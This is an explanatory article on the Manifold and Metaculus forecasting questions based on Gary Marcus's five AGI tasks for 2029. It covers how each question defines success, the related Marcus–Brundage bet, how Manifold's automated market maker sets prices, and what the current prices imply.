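# The Manifold questions on Gary Marcus's five AGI tasks for 2029

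## Marcus's 2022 challenge to Elon Musk and its five tasks

The Manifold questions on Gary Marcus's five AGI tasks are a numbered series on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In each question, traders bet on whether AI will be able to do one of the tasks in 2029: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a long program without bugs, or converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the dominant approach to AI, set out the tasks in May 2022 as the terms of a bet he offered Elon Musk.

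The dispute was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), as opposed to "narrow" AI that plays chess or predicts the shapes of proteins. On 30 May 2022, Musk tweeted that 2029 felt like "a pivotal year" and that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then. Marcus offered on Twitter to bet against it. The next day, having heard nothing, he published an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000. The Next Web (2022) reported both Musk's remark and Marcus's challenge.

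Marcus thought the term AGI was too vague to bet on, so he defined it as a flexible, general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed a human's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind whom Marcus credits with coining the term in its current sense, told him he was happy with that definition. But "resourcefulness" is also too vague to settle a bet, so Marcus turned the definition into tasks.

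### The five tasks

Marcus had not written the list with Musk in mind. Matthew Barnett, who was working with the forecasting site Metaculus, had recently asked him to name concrete things that AI would fail to do in the near future. Marcus answered together with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and his co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*, and then adapted their answer for the letter. He phrased every item as a prediction of failure ("In 2029, AI will not be able to...") and ordered them from the easiest for most people to those that call for real expertise. Turned round into things an AI would have to do, they are:

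1. "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on", including who the characters are, what they want and where they clash;
2. read a novel and "reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations", where the key is to go beyond the literal text;
3. "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen";
4. "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or from conversation with a user who is no expert, where gluing together code from existing libraries does not count;
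5. take "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature", written in ordinary language, and convert them into a symbolic form that a machine can verify.

The only number in the list is the 10,000 lines of code. The difficulty of the tasks depends mostly on the words "reliably", "competent" and "arbitrary", and Marcus did not say how many wrong answers about a novel, or how many failed meals, an AI could produce and still pass. But the letter was an opening offer, and Marcus ended it by inviting Musk to get in touch so that the two could agree on the ground rules. That conversation never took place, so anyone who later wanted to forecast the tasks had to supply the missing rules themselves.

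The film task has the longest history. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled about a third of the judges in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. It posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa and dodged questions. When asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "something between 2 and 4". Marcus, who retold the episode in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the Turing test rewarded evasion. In a post for *The New Yorker* that year, he instead proposed a "comprehension challenge" that a program could not pass by joking or changing the subject. The program would have to watch any television show or YouTube video and answer questions about it, such as why Walter White, the drug-making chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner killed.

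Two years later, Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, extended the idea to written stories, podcasts and still images. Their example was a just-published spy thriller with no study guide online yet. The machine would have to say which character leaked the secrets, whether the CIA director was good or evil, and why the protagonist flew to Moscow. Marcus's 2022 letter did not say that the book had to be new, though this condition matters for its task about novels too. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that language models could already discuss *Les Misérables*, a book that people have been writing about for a century and a half. He took Marcus to mean a new novel that nobody had yet discussed, so that the machine would have to work out the answers itself. He is very probably right, since the 2016 paper had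 specified a just-published thriller.

Paritosh and Marcus also had a three-person game for choosing a fair set of questions, though the bet used no part of it. The reader and the judge know the story, and the guesser does not. In each round, either the reader or the guesser poses a question, both answer it, and the judge tries to tell from the unsigned answers which of them knows the story. The questions and answers then go up on a shared whiteboard, so the guesser gradually learns the plot. Once the judge can do no better than chance, the whiteboard holds roughly what one person would expect another to have taken from the story. Pooling the questions from many such games produces a test.

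The kitchen task extends what Marcus called Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "cup of coffee benchmark". Accounts of Wozniak's remark differ. According to Assembly Magazine, he dared some 15-year-old inventor to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup. In Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an undated report on a workshop at the University of Tennessee, the writer remembers him saying in an interview that there would never be such a robot, and turns the remark into a full test. In that test, the robot starts at the front door of a typical home. It must knock, explain itself to the householder, find the kitchen and the coffee things, make the coffee to taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

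The Foresight report has a good argument for using coffee-making as a test of general intelligence. If you only wanted coffee, you would build a coffee machine into the robot. Programming every movement for every pot, cupboard and worktop would cost far more, so the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. The writer adds that most ten-year-olds could pass after a little practice. Marcus made the task harder by requiring the work of a competent cook, and he kept the main difficulty of the coffee test, that nobody has prepared the kitchen for the robot.

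He named no forerunner for the coding and proof tasks. The ban on gluing libraries together presumably exists because a long program can consist mostly of other people's tested code, and assembling it would show little about an AI's ability to write its own. The proof task is what mathematicians call formalization. A published proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a proof-checking program accepts no gaps, so whoever converts the proof has to understand it well enough to supply the missing steps. The word "arbitrary" rules out choosing only branches of mathematics where this is easy.

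### Three out of five

Musk would win if AI managed at least three of the five tasks in 2029; otherwise Marcus would win. With only one or two, Marcus wrote, "we can't very well say we have nailed the general part" of artificial general intelligence. A machine that can only formalize proofs, for example, is a narrow system, however impressive.

In June 2024 Marcus added what he called a clarification to the letter, requiring a single system to do all three tasks because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". This follows from his reason for the rule, but the sentence he published in 2022 had no such condition, and someone who had accepted the bet on that wording could reasonably have complained. The note makes the bet harder for Marcus to lose, because separate models for watching films, coding and writing proofs no longer count as a win for the other side.

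Only the kitchen task requires a body, so under this rule an AI without one could win the bet for Musk by completing three of the other four tasks. Marcus did not discuss this consequence.

### Why Marcus expected to win

Marcus spent most of the letter arguing that seven years would be too short. He began with Musk's forecasting record. In 2015 Musk said true self-driving cars were two years away, and by Marcus's account he had said much the same every year since.

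The more serious argument concerned rare situations. The systems of 2022 relied on deep learning, in which a large neural network picks up patterns from examples. Everyday situations supply plenty of examples, so the systems handle them well, which can make the problem look nearly solved. But there is a long tail of unusual situations, each with hardly any data. People handle those by reasoning from incomplete information, and Marcus thought deep learning had no good substitute for that. A driverless car does fine in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggles in snow. A few weeks before the letter, a Tesla whose driver had "summoned" it ran into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Marcus said that no robust solution was known, though he did not call the problem unsolvable.

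This argument explains why the tasks use the words "arbitrary kitchen", "arbitrary proofs" and "reliably", which make the unusual cases count. An AI that can cook in nine kitchens out of ten has learned the common ones, but in Marcus's view the difficulty is in handling the tenth.

Marcus next argued that intelligence has many parts. He quoted the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who hold that different parts of the mind work in different ways, so that seeing a colour has little in common with planning a holiday. Marcus wrote that deep learning was good at recognizing objects but much weaker at planning, reading and common sense. He had been showing audiences a pie chart of these strengths and weaknesses for about five years, with hardly any changes. He thought the field needed many more techniques, and that seven years might not be enough to invent them, combine them and get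 them out of the laboratory. A general-purpose household robot seemed especially distant to him because homes vary much more than roads do.

His last reason was that nobody had a proper method for building complex cognitive systems, and that engineers fixed one fault only to cause another. Programmers can debug ordinary software by reading the code and eliminating causes one at a time. They can't do this with a neural network, so they resort to more data, more layers and another round of training. Marcus pointed to Facebook's published logbook from training its language model OPT, which candidly records how messy the process was.

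The strength of these arguments depends on whether deep learning could extend to more parts of intelligence without new ideas. Seven years looks very short if each part needs its own technique, but the breadth of intelligence is much less of an obstacle if one technique keeps improving across many parts at once. Marcus gave reasons to think that separate techniques were more likely to be needed, but apart from the household robot, he did not connect those reasons to particular tasks. Language models in 2022 could already write a few dozen lines of working code, and he did not explain what would keep them from reaching 10,000.

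### The stake, and Musk's silence

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's $100,000, other experts joined in, and within days the offer reached $500,000. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, published in *Fortune* on 3 June, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that the sum was trivial for Musk but significant for them, and that public figures who talk up AI should stand by their claims. Ben Goertzel, one of the best-known advocates of AGI research, tweeted that passing the tests would be real progress.

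Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, had suggested hosting the bet on Long Bets, a site for public wagers on long-range predictions in which the money goes to charity. According to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk weighed in on artificial general intelligence* (2022), the site's co-founder Kevin Kelly promised Marcus all the help he might need and offered to put the bet beside an older one between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Marcus told VentureBeat that it would be "terrific fun" if Musk answered and that he was not surprised by Musk's silence.

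No public reply from Musk to the 2022 challenge has surfaced, so the bet remains a proposal. In April 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that neither he nor *The Wall Street Journal* heard back. On 31 August 2026, Musk forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says that he offered to bet another $1 million against that forecast and again got no response. The newer forecast excludes anything that involves "shaping atoms", so it would cover four of the five tasks but not the cooking.

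### From the letter to the forecasting sites

No bet was made, but within weeks of the letter Barnett posted all five tasks as forecasting questions on Metaculus. Users of the site estimate the probability of an event rather than trade on it, and the site pools their estimates into a single forecast. For example, its page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, about a separate wager Marcus made in 2024, pools the estimates of 54 people. The site also has a question on whether more than two of the original tasks will be achieved before 2030, which is close to the three-of-five rule.

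Manifold is a prediction market where any user can open a question and others buy shares in YES or NO with play money called mana (Ṁ). The person who opened the question normally decides how it resolves. Vincent Luczkow, who uses the name vluzko, opened the five questions in the "Gary Marcus benchmark" series, which are numbered in the order of the letter. He treats each task separately and allows "any AI" to perform it, so the single-system condition does not apply. In the description of *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, he quotes Marcus's wording and adds that he, not Marcus, will judge the outcome.

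## What each Manifold question counts as success

Luczkow loosened Marcus's coding task a great deal and his proof task somewhat, and made the novel task slightly stricter. The titles of the film and kitchen questions keep Marcus's phrases without quantifying them.

Luczkow reserves the judging for himself and sets the same deadline for the novel, code and proof questions. "In 2029" could mean the start or the end of the year, and he chose the end, so an AI that first succeeds in November 2029 would count. It is now less clear that he will do the judging. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* includes his statement that he will, but another copy of the page adds that Manifold manages and resolves the question. Traders can't tell from this whether he or the site's staff would make the final decision in a dispute.

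All five question titles in *Markets by Vincent Luczkow* refer to "any AI". If in 2029 one model answered questions about novels, another wrote the software and a third formalized proofs, three questions would resolve YES, but Marcus would still win his bet because he requires a single system. The list has no question on the three-of-five rule. Metaculus has one, but its title doesn't state the single-system requirement either.

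### Novels and films

A trader on Manifold suggested that a chatbot could pass the novel test by learning from study guides and term papers, since it could then explain why Lady Macbeth washes her hands. Luczkow replied that he would not use *Macbeth*, because the play and most of the criticism about it are in the training data. He plans to take a novel published after the model was trained, put the whole text in the prompt and ask questions about it.

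Marcus's letter did not require a new book, so this requirement makes the task harder in principle than the original. Luczkow is lenient in another respect, because the AI can consult the entire text while it answers. The same trader asked whether the answers had to match an undergraduate thesis. They don't, because Luczkow will ask questions rather than set essays.

He has not said how many questions he will ask or how many wrong answers he will allow. He quotes Marcus's remark that the key is to go beyond the literal text, but doesn't say how far. Another trader posted a very short story that gives some idea of what going beyond the text involves. A man walks past a mental hospital every morning and hears the patients behind the fence chanting "10". One day he looks through a hole, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11". The reader has to infer what the patients are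 counting. Questions about a novel can require the same kind of inference from clues hundreds of pages apart.

To succeed on the film question, the AI must "accurately tell you what is going on". The wording is almost Marcus's own, and "accurately" is as vague here as it was in his letter. Luczkow's rule about new novels would make sense for films too.

### The kitchen

Luczkow's title for the kitchen question repeats Marcus's phrase "competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". A question outside Luczkow's series, Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, has a much more exact test. It copies its criteria from a Metaculus question, Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, and will resolve the same way.

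To pass, a robot must cook at least twenty dishes in at least three kitchens it did not see in training, in a credible public demonstration before 1 January 2030. The dishes must come from an ordinary cookbook, combine at least three ingredients and take more work than putting everything on a plate and microwaving it. The robot gets up to a week to learn where things are and how to use them. It can take at most 130% of a professional cook's average time, so it has 52 minutes for a meal that takes a professional 40. It can fail on at most 1% of dishes, and a failure is anything that stops it from making the intended dish in edible form.

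The 1% limit is hard to check. In a demonstration of twenty or even sixty dishes, a single ruined dish puts the failure rate above 1%, so the robot has to be perfect. But a robot that ruins one dish in twenty on average would still get through twenty in a row about 36% of the time. It takes roughly 300 dishes without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The criteria leave the ruling to the discretion of Metaculus's administrators, and they would probably have to use that discretion here.

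Three is also a small sample of "arbitrary" kitchens, and whoever runs the demonstration could choose tidy, modern ones. The week of preparation removes some of the surprise, although a human cook in a new job also gets time to learn where things are.

### Code

Luczkow departs furthest from Marcus on the coding task. In Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, he drops the "bug-free" requirement because he finds it "silly" and "untestable". He is right that it is untestable in practice, since a program that passes every test may still contain bugs. Readers of Astral Codex Ten had similar complaints about Marcus's version. One pointed out that people can't consistently write 10,000 bug-free lines either, and another thought a sharp definition of "bug-free" would probably take 10,000 lines itself.

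Luczkow instead compares the AI with a person. The AI's program must have at least 10,000 lines and no more bugs than a human's implementation. He says he will use his subjective impression to weigh many small bugs against a few significant ones.

Luczkow also ignores the ban on gluing libraries together, because he doesn't know what Marcus meant by it, or whether it would require the AI to write 10,000 lines of assembly, the low-level language just above machine instructions. He will accept code that uses libraries no more heavily than human programmers do. This rule is sensible, since nearly all working software depends on libraries, but it allows programs whose hardest parts were written by other people.

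Luczkow later added clarifications that make the test even easier. He would accept a benchmark that compares human and AI code under a hired consultant's conditions, with follow-up questions, tests and multiple submissions allowed. He would also accept an AI that fails at highly specialized projects but handles typical ones, such as a website, a library of data structures or standard machine-learning workflows. The AI wouldn't need to be able to write highly secure code or an efficient optimizing compiler (a program that translates source code into fast machine instructions). He sets the bar at small or medium projects that a median programmer at a big technology company could do. He gives no success rate, so his version largely drops Marcus's word "reliably".

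For example, suppose a system asks a bakery owner a few questions and then writes a 12,000-line ordering website using a standard web framework. Testers find nine small bugs in it, compared with eleven in a hired programmer's version. The same system can't write an optimizing compiler. Luczkow would accept this system. Under Marcus's wording, the nine bugs are enough to fail it, and the framework might count as glued-together library code. It is less clear whether being unable to write the compiler would also fail it. Marcus put no limit on the kind of program, so an AI that writes code "reliably" should arguably be able to write compilers too, but he also mentioned non-expert users, who rarely ask for one.

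### Proofs

Marcus wrote "arbitrary proofs", which on a strict reading means all of them. Luczkow will accept an AI that can formalize at least 75% of the proofs published in 2029 in the mathematics categories of arXiv, where mathematicians post their papers. When a trader asked whether an AI that formalized the routine proofs but failed on the complicated ones would count, Luczkow repeated the 75% figure.

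Read literally, this criterion covers only proofs from 2029, so it can't be tested before then. The full set won't be complete until the last day of the year, which is also the deadline. Luczkow would presumably test a sample. If he drew 100 proofs at random, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, so an AI with a success rate close to 75% could pass or fail by luck.

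He counts proofs rather than papers. A mathematics paper often has many short proofs of minor steps, called lemmas, and one long proof of the main theorem. An AI might therefore reach 75% by formalizing nearly all the lemmas but few of the main theorems.

In the comments on Manifold, Luczkow added two conditions that make the task harder. The translation must be faithful to the original proof, so a different valid proof of the same theorem doesn't count. The AI must also translate the theorem's statement without human help. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't confirm that this statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. An AI could formalize a weaker theorem and prove that instead, so someone who understands the mathematics has to compare the two statements.

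Requiring a faithful translation is a problem when the original proof is wrong, because a mistaken step won't pass the checker and fixing it makes the translation less faithful. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that many published proofs contain errors or skip key steps, even when the underlying idea is sound. Luczkow doesn't say how much repair he would accept, but the 25% allowance leaves room for papers like these.

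For both code and proofs, he doesn't require the AI to handle the hardest cases, so both questions could resolve YES even if Marcus was right about the long tail.

### The Metaculus versions

Barnett's questions on Metaculus stay closer to Marcus's wording than the Manifold questions do, at least in their titles. *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* keeps the word "arbitrary", and the title of the coding question keeps "reliably", "bug-free" and "more than 10,000 lines". The two sites' questions are much more alike for the first two tasks. Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* has nearly the same title as Luczkow's question.

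| Task | Luczkow's question on Manifold | Barnett's question on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Film | Accurately tell what is going on | Tell accurately what is going on |
| Novel | Answer questions reliably about a book newer than the model, with the full text in the prompt | Answer questions about a novel reliably |
| Kitchen | Competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Three unseen kitchens, twenty non-trivial dishes, at most 1% failures, at most 130% of a professional's time |
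| Code | At least 10,000 lines, no more bugs than a human's version, normal use of libraries, typical projects only | More than 10,000 lines, bug-free, reliably |
| Proofs | At least 75% of arXiv mathematics proofs from 2029, faithful, statement included | Arbitrary proofs from the literature |
| Deadline | End of 2029 | Before 2030 |

The two coding questions cover different events. The bakery website would count as success for Luczkow but not under the Metaculus title as written, so the two forecasts could differ even if the forecasters agree about AI.

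### Objections to the tasks

Barnett found most of the tasks Marcus sent him vague and hard to turn into tests, and he complained that Marcus had attached no probability to them. He also thought deep learning could probably master all of them with enough trial and error, even if 2029 was too soon.

He is right about the vagueness. Marcus could reply that he had invited Musk to settle the ground rules with him, and Barnett's own kitchen question shows that it is possible to turn "competent" and "arbitrary" into numbers. But a robot that ruins 2% of its dishes would fail the test, even though it would be a more dependable cook than many people.

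Bill Benzon, who trained as a literary critic, raised a more practical problem with the film and novel tasks. He thinks Marcus underestimated how hard it is to get even the literal story right. Professional reviews and Wikipedia summaries contain plot errors. He wanted three to five experts to choose the film in advance, write the questions, try them on ordinary viewers and publish the range of answers. Without this preparation, a judge would not know what to expect from a machine.

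Benzon used *Jaws* as an example. One question was how many people the shark kills. The answer is five, but the film never shows one of the deaths, a fisherman's, and viewers have to infer it from a wrecked boat and a body. Benzon had to check that death himself, and he would accept an answer that left it out. He would be stricter about why a woman offers $3,000 for killing the shark, since any viewer should see that it killed her son. His own answers call the shark expert Cooper instead of Hooper, an error that supports his case for testing the questions first.

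Benzon's example for novels was *Wuthering Heights*, which opens near the end of its story. A visitor, Lockwood, wrongly guesses how the people in the house are related, and then a housekeeper tells him about events that began thirty years earlier. Benzon argued that putting those events in order and explaining why Lockwood guessed as he did are both fair tests, even though neither requires literary interpretation.

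Luczkow's plan doesn't include this preparation. He will choose the book, write the questions and mark the answers alone. That may do no harm if the questions are plainly about the plot, but a trader on Manifold suggested asking who the protagonist of Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is, and critics still argue about how to read that book. An AI could fail a question like that for disagreeing with Luczkow. He insists on a new novel, so he can't use Benzon's classics, but he could still use Benzon's method by having a few people read the new book and answer the same questions first.

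Other critics complained that hardly any human could pass. On the proof question, a trader said that an average mathematics PhD couldn't do it. Luczkow agreed and said he certainly couldn't either. He still thought the question was fair, because Marcus wasn't claiming to capture human abilities exactly, and that it was interesting regardless. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten guessed that fewer than half of all people could do even three of the five tasks. Another replied that most intelligent adults could do the film and novel tasks, and that a fair number could cook if the food didn't have to be restaurant quality.

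If the second commenter is right, an ordinary adult who cooks at home would just about pass the three-of-five test. An AI without a body would find it harder, because it would have to pass at least one of the two expert tasks. Formalization takes insight as well as patience, because published proofs have gaps to fill. One reply to the complaint overlooked this in suggesting that formalization might resemble multiplying ten-digit numbers, which most people fail at only because it is long and fiddly. The complaint does show that failing the expert tasks would be little evidence that an AI falls short of ordinary human intelligence, though success would still be impressive.

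### The 2024 bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus finally got a bet, with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which they wrote together, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, all for charity, so the bet is a good one for him only if he thinks he is at least 91% likely to win. The two will agree on a panel of judges with broad discretion, who may take months to decide and consult anyone they like.

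Marcus and Brundage left the kitchen task and all other tasks involving physical action out of their bet. They did this because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

Their rule on the number of systems falls between Luczkow's "any AI" and Marcus's single system. Ten completely separate systems don't count, but some tailoring to each task is fine if the cost is reasonable. No one has to have performed a task by the deadline, whereas Barnett's kitchen robot has to cook in public. The judges only have to find the task feasible at a modest cost, and the bet's suggested figure is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task.

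The film and novel tasks are clearer than they were in 2022. The film must be mainstream and one the AI has not seen, and the AI may not read reviews. It must know when to laugh and summarize the film without giving away spoilers or inventing anything. The novel must also be new and mainstream, and the AI must go beyond the literal text in ways "clear to ordinary people". This wording meets part of Benzon's objection because it ties the standard to what ordinary readers would notice. The coding task kept its 2022 wording, including "bug-free" and the ban on gluing libraries together.

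The proof task changed most, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns with Ernest Davis, who originally framed it. The judges are to use only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that need only a limited amount of extra reading to connect to them. The AI therefore doesn't have to formalize decades of earlier work first, a problem Luczkow's criterion doesn't address. But it must succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A system with a 75% chance on each paper, roughly Luczkow's pass mark, would manage that about once in 300 attempts. It would need a success rate of nearly 97% per paper to have an even chance.

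Most of the new tasks are unrelated to the 2022 list. They include writing obituaries without made-up facts, learning a new video game within hours and drafting legal briefs that cite only real cases. Three others are much harder: producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so even if an AI does the other seven, it must also do one of these three for him to win. A reader commented under the post that those three verge on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

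## What the prices say and how they are formed

The price of a question on Manifold is the price of a YES share. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, a YES share pays Ṁ1 if the question resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, and a NO share does the reverse. A trader who gives the novel question a 90% chance should pay up to Ṁ0.90 for a YES share, and would expect to profit by buying one at Ṁ0.81. Traders who think the price is too low push it up by buying YES shares, and those who think it is too high push it down, which is why people read a price of 81% as a probability.

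Traders don't have to find someone to take the other side. They trade with an automated market maker, a formula with its own pool of YES and NO shares, which the question's opening fee pays for. Each Ṁ1 a trader spends becomes one YES share and one NO share, because the pair is worth exactly Ṁ1 whatever happens. Both go into the pool, and the trader then takes out enough of the wanted shares to restore a fixed relation between the two piles. If the question opened at 50%, the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares has to stay constant, and the price is:

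price of YES = NO shares ÷ (YES shares + NO shares)

Suppose the pool holds 100 shares of each kind, so the product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. A trader spends Ṁ20 on YES, which adds 20 shares of each kind to the pool. To bring the product back to 10,000, the pool keeps all 120 NO shares but only 83.3 YES shares. The trader gets the other 36.7 YES shares, and the price rises to 120 ÷ 203.3, or about 59%. Before fees, the trader gains Ṁ16.7 if the question resolves YES and loses Ṁ20 if it resolves NO.

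If a question opened at a probability *p* other than 50%, the constant is the weighted product YES^*p* × NO^(1−*p*). The price is then *p* when the pool holds equal numbers of YES and NO shares.

A bet moves the price much less in a large pool than in a small one. In a pool of 1,000 shares of each kind, the same Ṁ20 moves the price only from 50% to 51%. In a code example on Docs.rs, a software documentation site, the pool starts with 3 YES shares and 2 NO shares, and Ṁ1 buys two YES shares and moves the price from 40% to 60%.

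### The prices so far

The newest full set of prices, from June 2026 at the latest, comes from a third-party listing of Luczkow's questions. The table adds earlier Manifold prices and the forecasts on Metaculus. The kitchen task has a second Manifold price, from Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, which copies Barnett's stricter test. The Metaculus forecast for the coding task appears beside a related question, LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (2023).

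| Task | Source | Date | Probability | People | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | Metaculus | December 2024 | 99% | – | – |
| Film | Luczkow | By June 2026 | 87% | 93 | Ṁ27k |
| Novel | Metaculus | December 2024 | 99% | 402 | – |
| Novel | Manifold | April 2025 | 96% | 116 | Ṁ45k |
| Novel | Luczkow | By June 2026 | 81% | 127 | Ṁ55k |
| Kitchen, strict test | Barnett | December 2024 | 26% | 308 | – |
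| Kitchen, strict test | Manifold | September 2025 | 24% | 12 | Ṁ327 |
| Kitchen | Luczkow | By June 2026 | 50% | 118 | Ṁ15k |
| Code | Manifold | July 2025 | 80% | 112 | Ṁ25k |
| Code | LordNPython | Autumn 2025 | 95% | 237 | – |
| Code | Luczkow | By June 2026 | 91% | 116 | Ṁ27k |
| Proofs | Manifold | September 2024 | 70% | 88 | Ṁ13k |
| Proofs | Manifold | April 2025 | 82% | 97 | Ṁ14k |
| Proofs | Manifold | About autumn 2025 | 83% | 98 | Ṁ14k |
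| Proofs | Luczkow | By June 2026 | 77% | 105 | Ṁ19k |
| Proofs | Metaculus | By August 2026 | 95.8% | 140 | – |
| More than two of the five | Metaculus | January 2025 | 96% | – | – |

The novel question has the strangest price. It fell by 15 points in about a year, even though AI did not get worse at reading. The question gained only 11 traders and about Ṁ10,000 in trading volume over that period, so a few sellers could have caused the fall. They may have wanted their mana back or doubted how Luczkow would rule.

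The kitchen questions have different prices mostly because they set different tests. Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's* coffee test requires only making a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house, and its price was 73% even though its deadline is a year earlier than Luczkow's. Luczkow's question, which doesn't define "competent cook", is at 50%, and the version with twenty dishes and a 1% failure limit is at 24%. These prices come from different dates, and the highest and lowest come from 22 and 12 traders respectively, but the order is what one would expect from the wording.

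On the other four tasks, Metaculus's forecasts are higher than Manifold's newest prices, although its question titles are closer to Marcus's demanding wording. Metaculus users were already optimistic in June 2022, when Barnett posted the tasks. Scott Alexander concluded from the forecasts that Musk would probably win, and wrote on Astral Codex Ten that anyone with a spare $500,000 could expect to profit by taking the bet in Musk's place. But in January 2025 Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet with Brundage, which covers ten harder tasks and runs to the end of 2027.

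### The chance of three out of five

Luczkow's five prices put limits on the chance that AI does at least three of the tasks. If the tasks were independent, like five separate coin tosses with different coins, the newest prices would imply:

- a 49% chance that AI does all four tasks other than cooking, which is enough whatever happens in the kitchen;
- a 39% chance that it does exactly three of those four, which is also enough;
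- an 11% chance that it does exactly two of them, in which case the kitchen decides, at 50%.

Together these come to about 93% for three or more. The chance of all five is about 25%.

The tasks are not independent, though. The same companies work on several of them, often with the same models, so a breakthrough would help with more than one, and a collapse in funding would hurt them all. Luczkow also judges all five, or at least intends to, and someone who is strict about novels is likely to be strict about films. If the outcomes were fully dependent, so that AI did a lower-priced task only if it also did every higher-priced one, the chance of three or more would equal the third-highest price, 81%, and the chance of all five would equal the lowest, 50%. So dependence makes the bet less safe for Musk's side and success on all five tasks more likely.

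The figure could be lower still, but not below 68%. It would fall that far only if AI did either all four of the non-cooking tasks or exactly two of them, but never three, which is hard to imagine.

The Metaculus forecasts allow a rough check. I combined the site's late-2024 forecasts for the separate tasks with the 88% for code that Barnett's kitchen page listed that October. Together they imply a 99% chance that AI completes three or more tasks if the tasks are independent, and a 90% chance if they are fully dependent. The site's direct forecast was 96%, so its users seem to have allowed for some dependence, although different people answered each question.

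Filling gaps in a set of prices with older ones is risky. Combining the film's 87% with prices from April 2025 for the novel and proofs, July 2025 for code and September 2025 for the strict kitchen test still gives a 93% chance of three or more tasks, but the chance of all five drops to 13%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the kitchen price, because the 24% is for a harder test. Replacing it with Luczkow's 50% raises the chance of all five to 27%.

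Marcus's bet requires a single system to do the tasks, so none of these figures is the chance that he would lose it. Suppose that only a specialized program can formalize proofs and only a robot can cook. A single system would then have to manage all three remaining tasks: the film, the novel and the code. The prices imply a 64% chance of that if the three are independent and 81% if they are fully correlated. Both figures assume that one model can do all three if AI can do each of them, and would be lower otherwise. Marcus's stricter wording, especially for code, lowers the chance further.

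Traders are also much less confident about AGI itself. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2029?* was at 29% in April 2026, with 249 traders and a volume of Ṁ94,000. This is compatible with the 93%, because the AGI question closes on 1 January 2029, a year before Luczkow's, and describes a system that could in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. Since November 2025, a moderator's note has also tied the AGI question's outcome to another Manifold question, on the year in which AGI arrives. In September 2025, a list of related questions beside Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* showed a 42% chance of AGI before 2029 and a 19% chance that Marcus would say before 2030 that AGI had been achieved.

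### How far to trust the prices

Prediction markets are known to work less well when traders must wait a long time for a question to resolve. In a 2022 comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone speaking for Manifold conceded that prices on distant events can be inaccurate because it isn't worth it for traders to lock up money for ten years. Loans to traders were one possible remedy, but Manifold had not yet decided whether to prioritize them.

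Even a trader who is certain that the novel question will resolve YES has little incentive to push up its price. If the pool opened with 1,000 shares of each kind, moving the price from 81% to 95% would cost about Ṁ2,290 and buy about 2,550 shares. The profit would be Ṁ255, or 11%, and it might not arrive until the end of 2029. That is about 3% a year, counting from June 2026. The trader can sell earlier, and Manifold's *Updating docs* recommends this as a way to free up mana, but an early sale is profitable only if others have pushed the price up since then.

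Traders who bet NO on a high-priced question have less reason to mind the wait, because they stand to gain more relative to their stake. At a price of 81%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.19 and pays Ṁ1 if it wins, more than five times the stake. Long waits therefore tend to keep high prices too low, which may be part of why Manifold is below Metaculus on four of the tasks. The effect should be smallest for the kitchen task, where a winning bet on either side would double the trader's mana.

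Play money weakens traders' incentive to be right. Rational Animations' *Predicting the future with the power of the internet*, the script of a video that Manifold sponsored for a joke fee of Ṁ15, raises this worry and answers it with evidence from Luczkow. In October 2022 he compared the price of every YES/NO question on Manifold, taken halfway through the question's life, with its outcome. The prices were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the questions priced at 70% resolved YES, and likewise at other prices.

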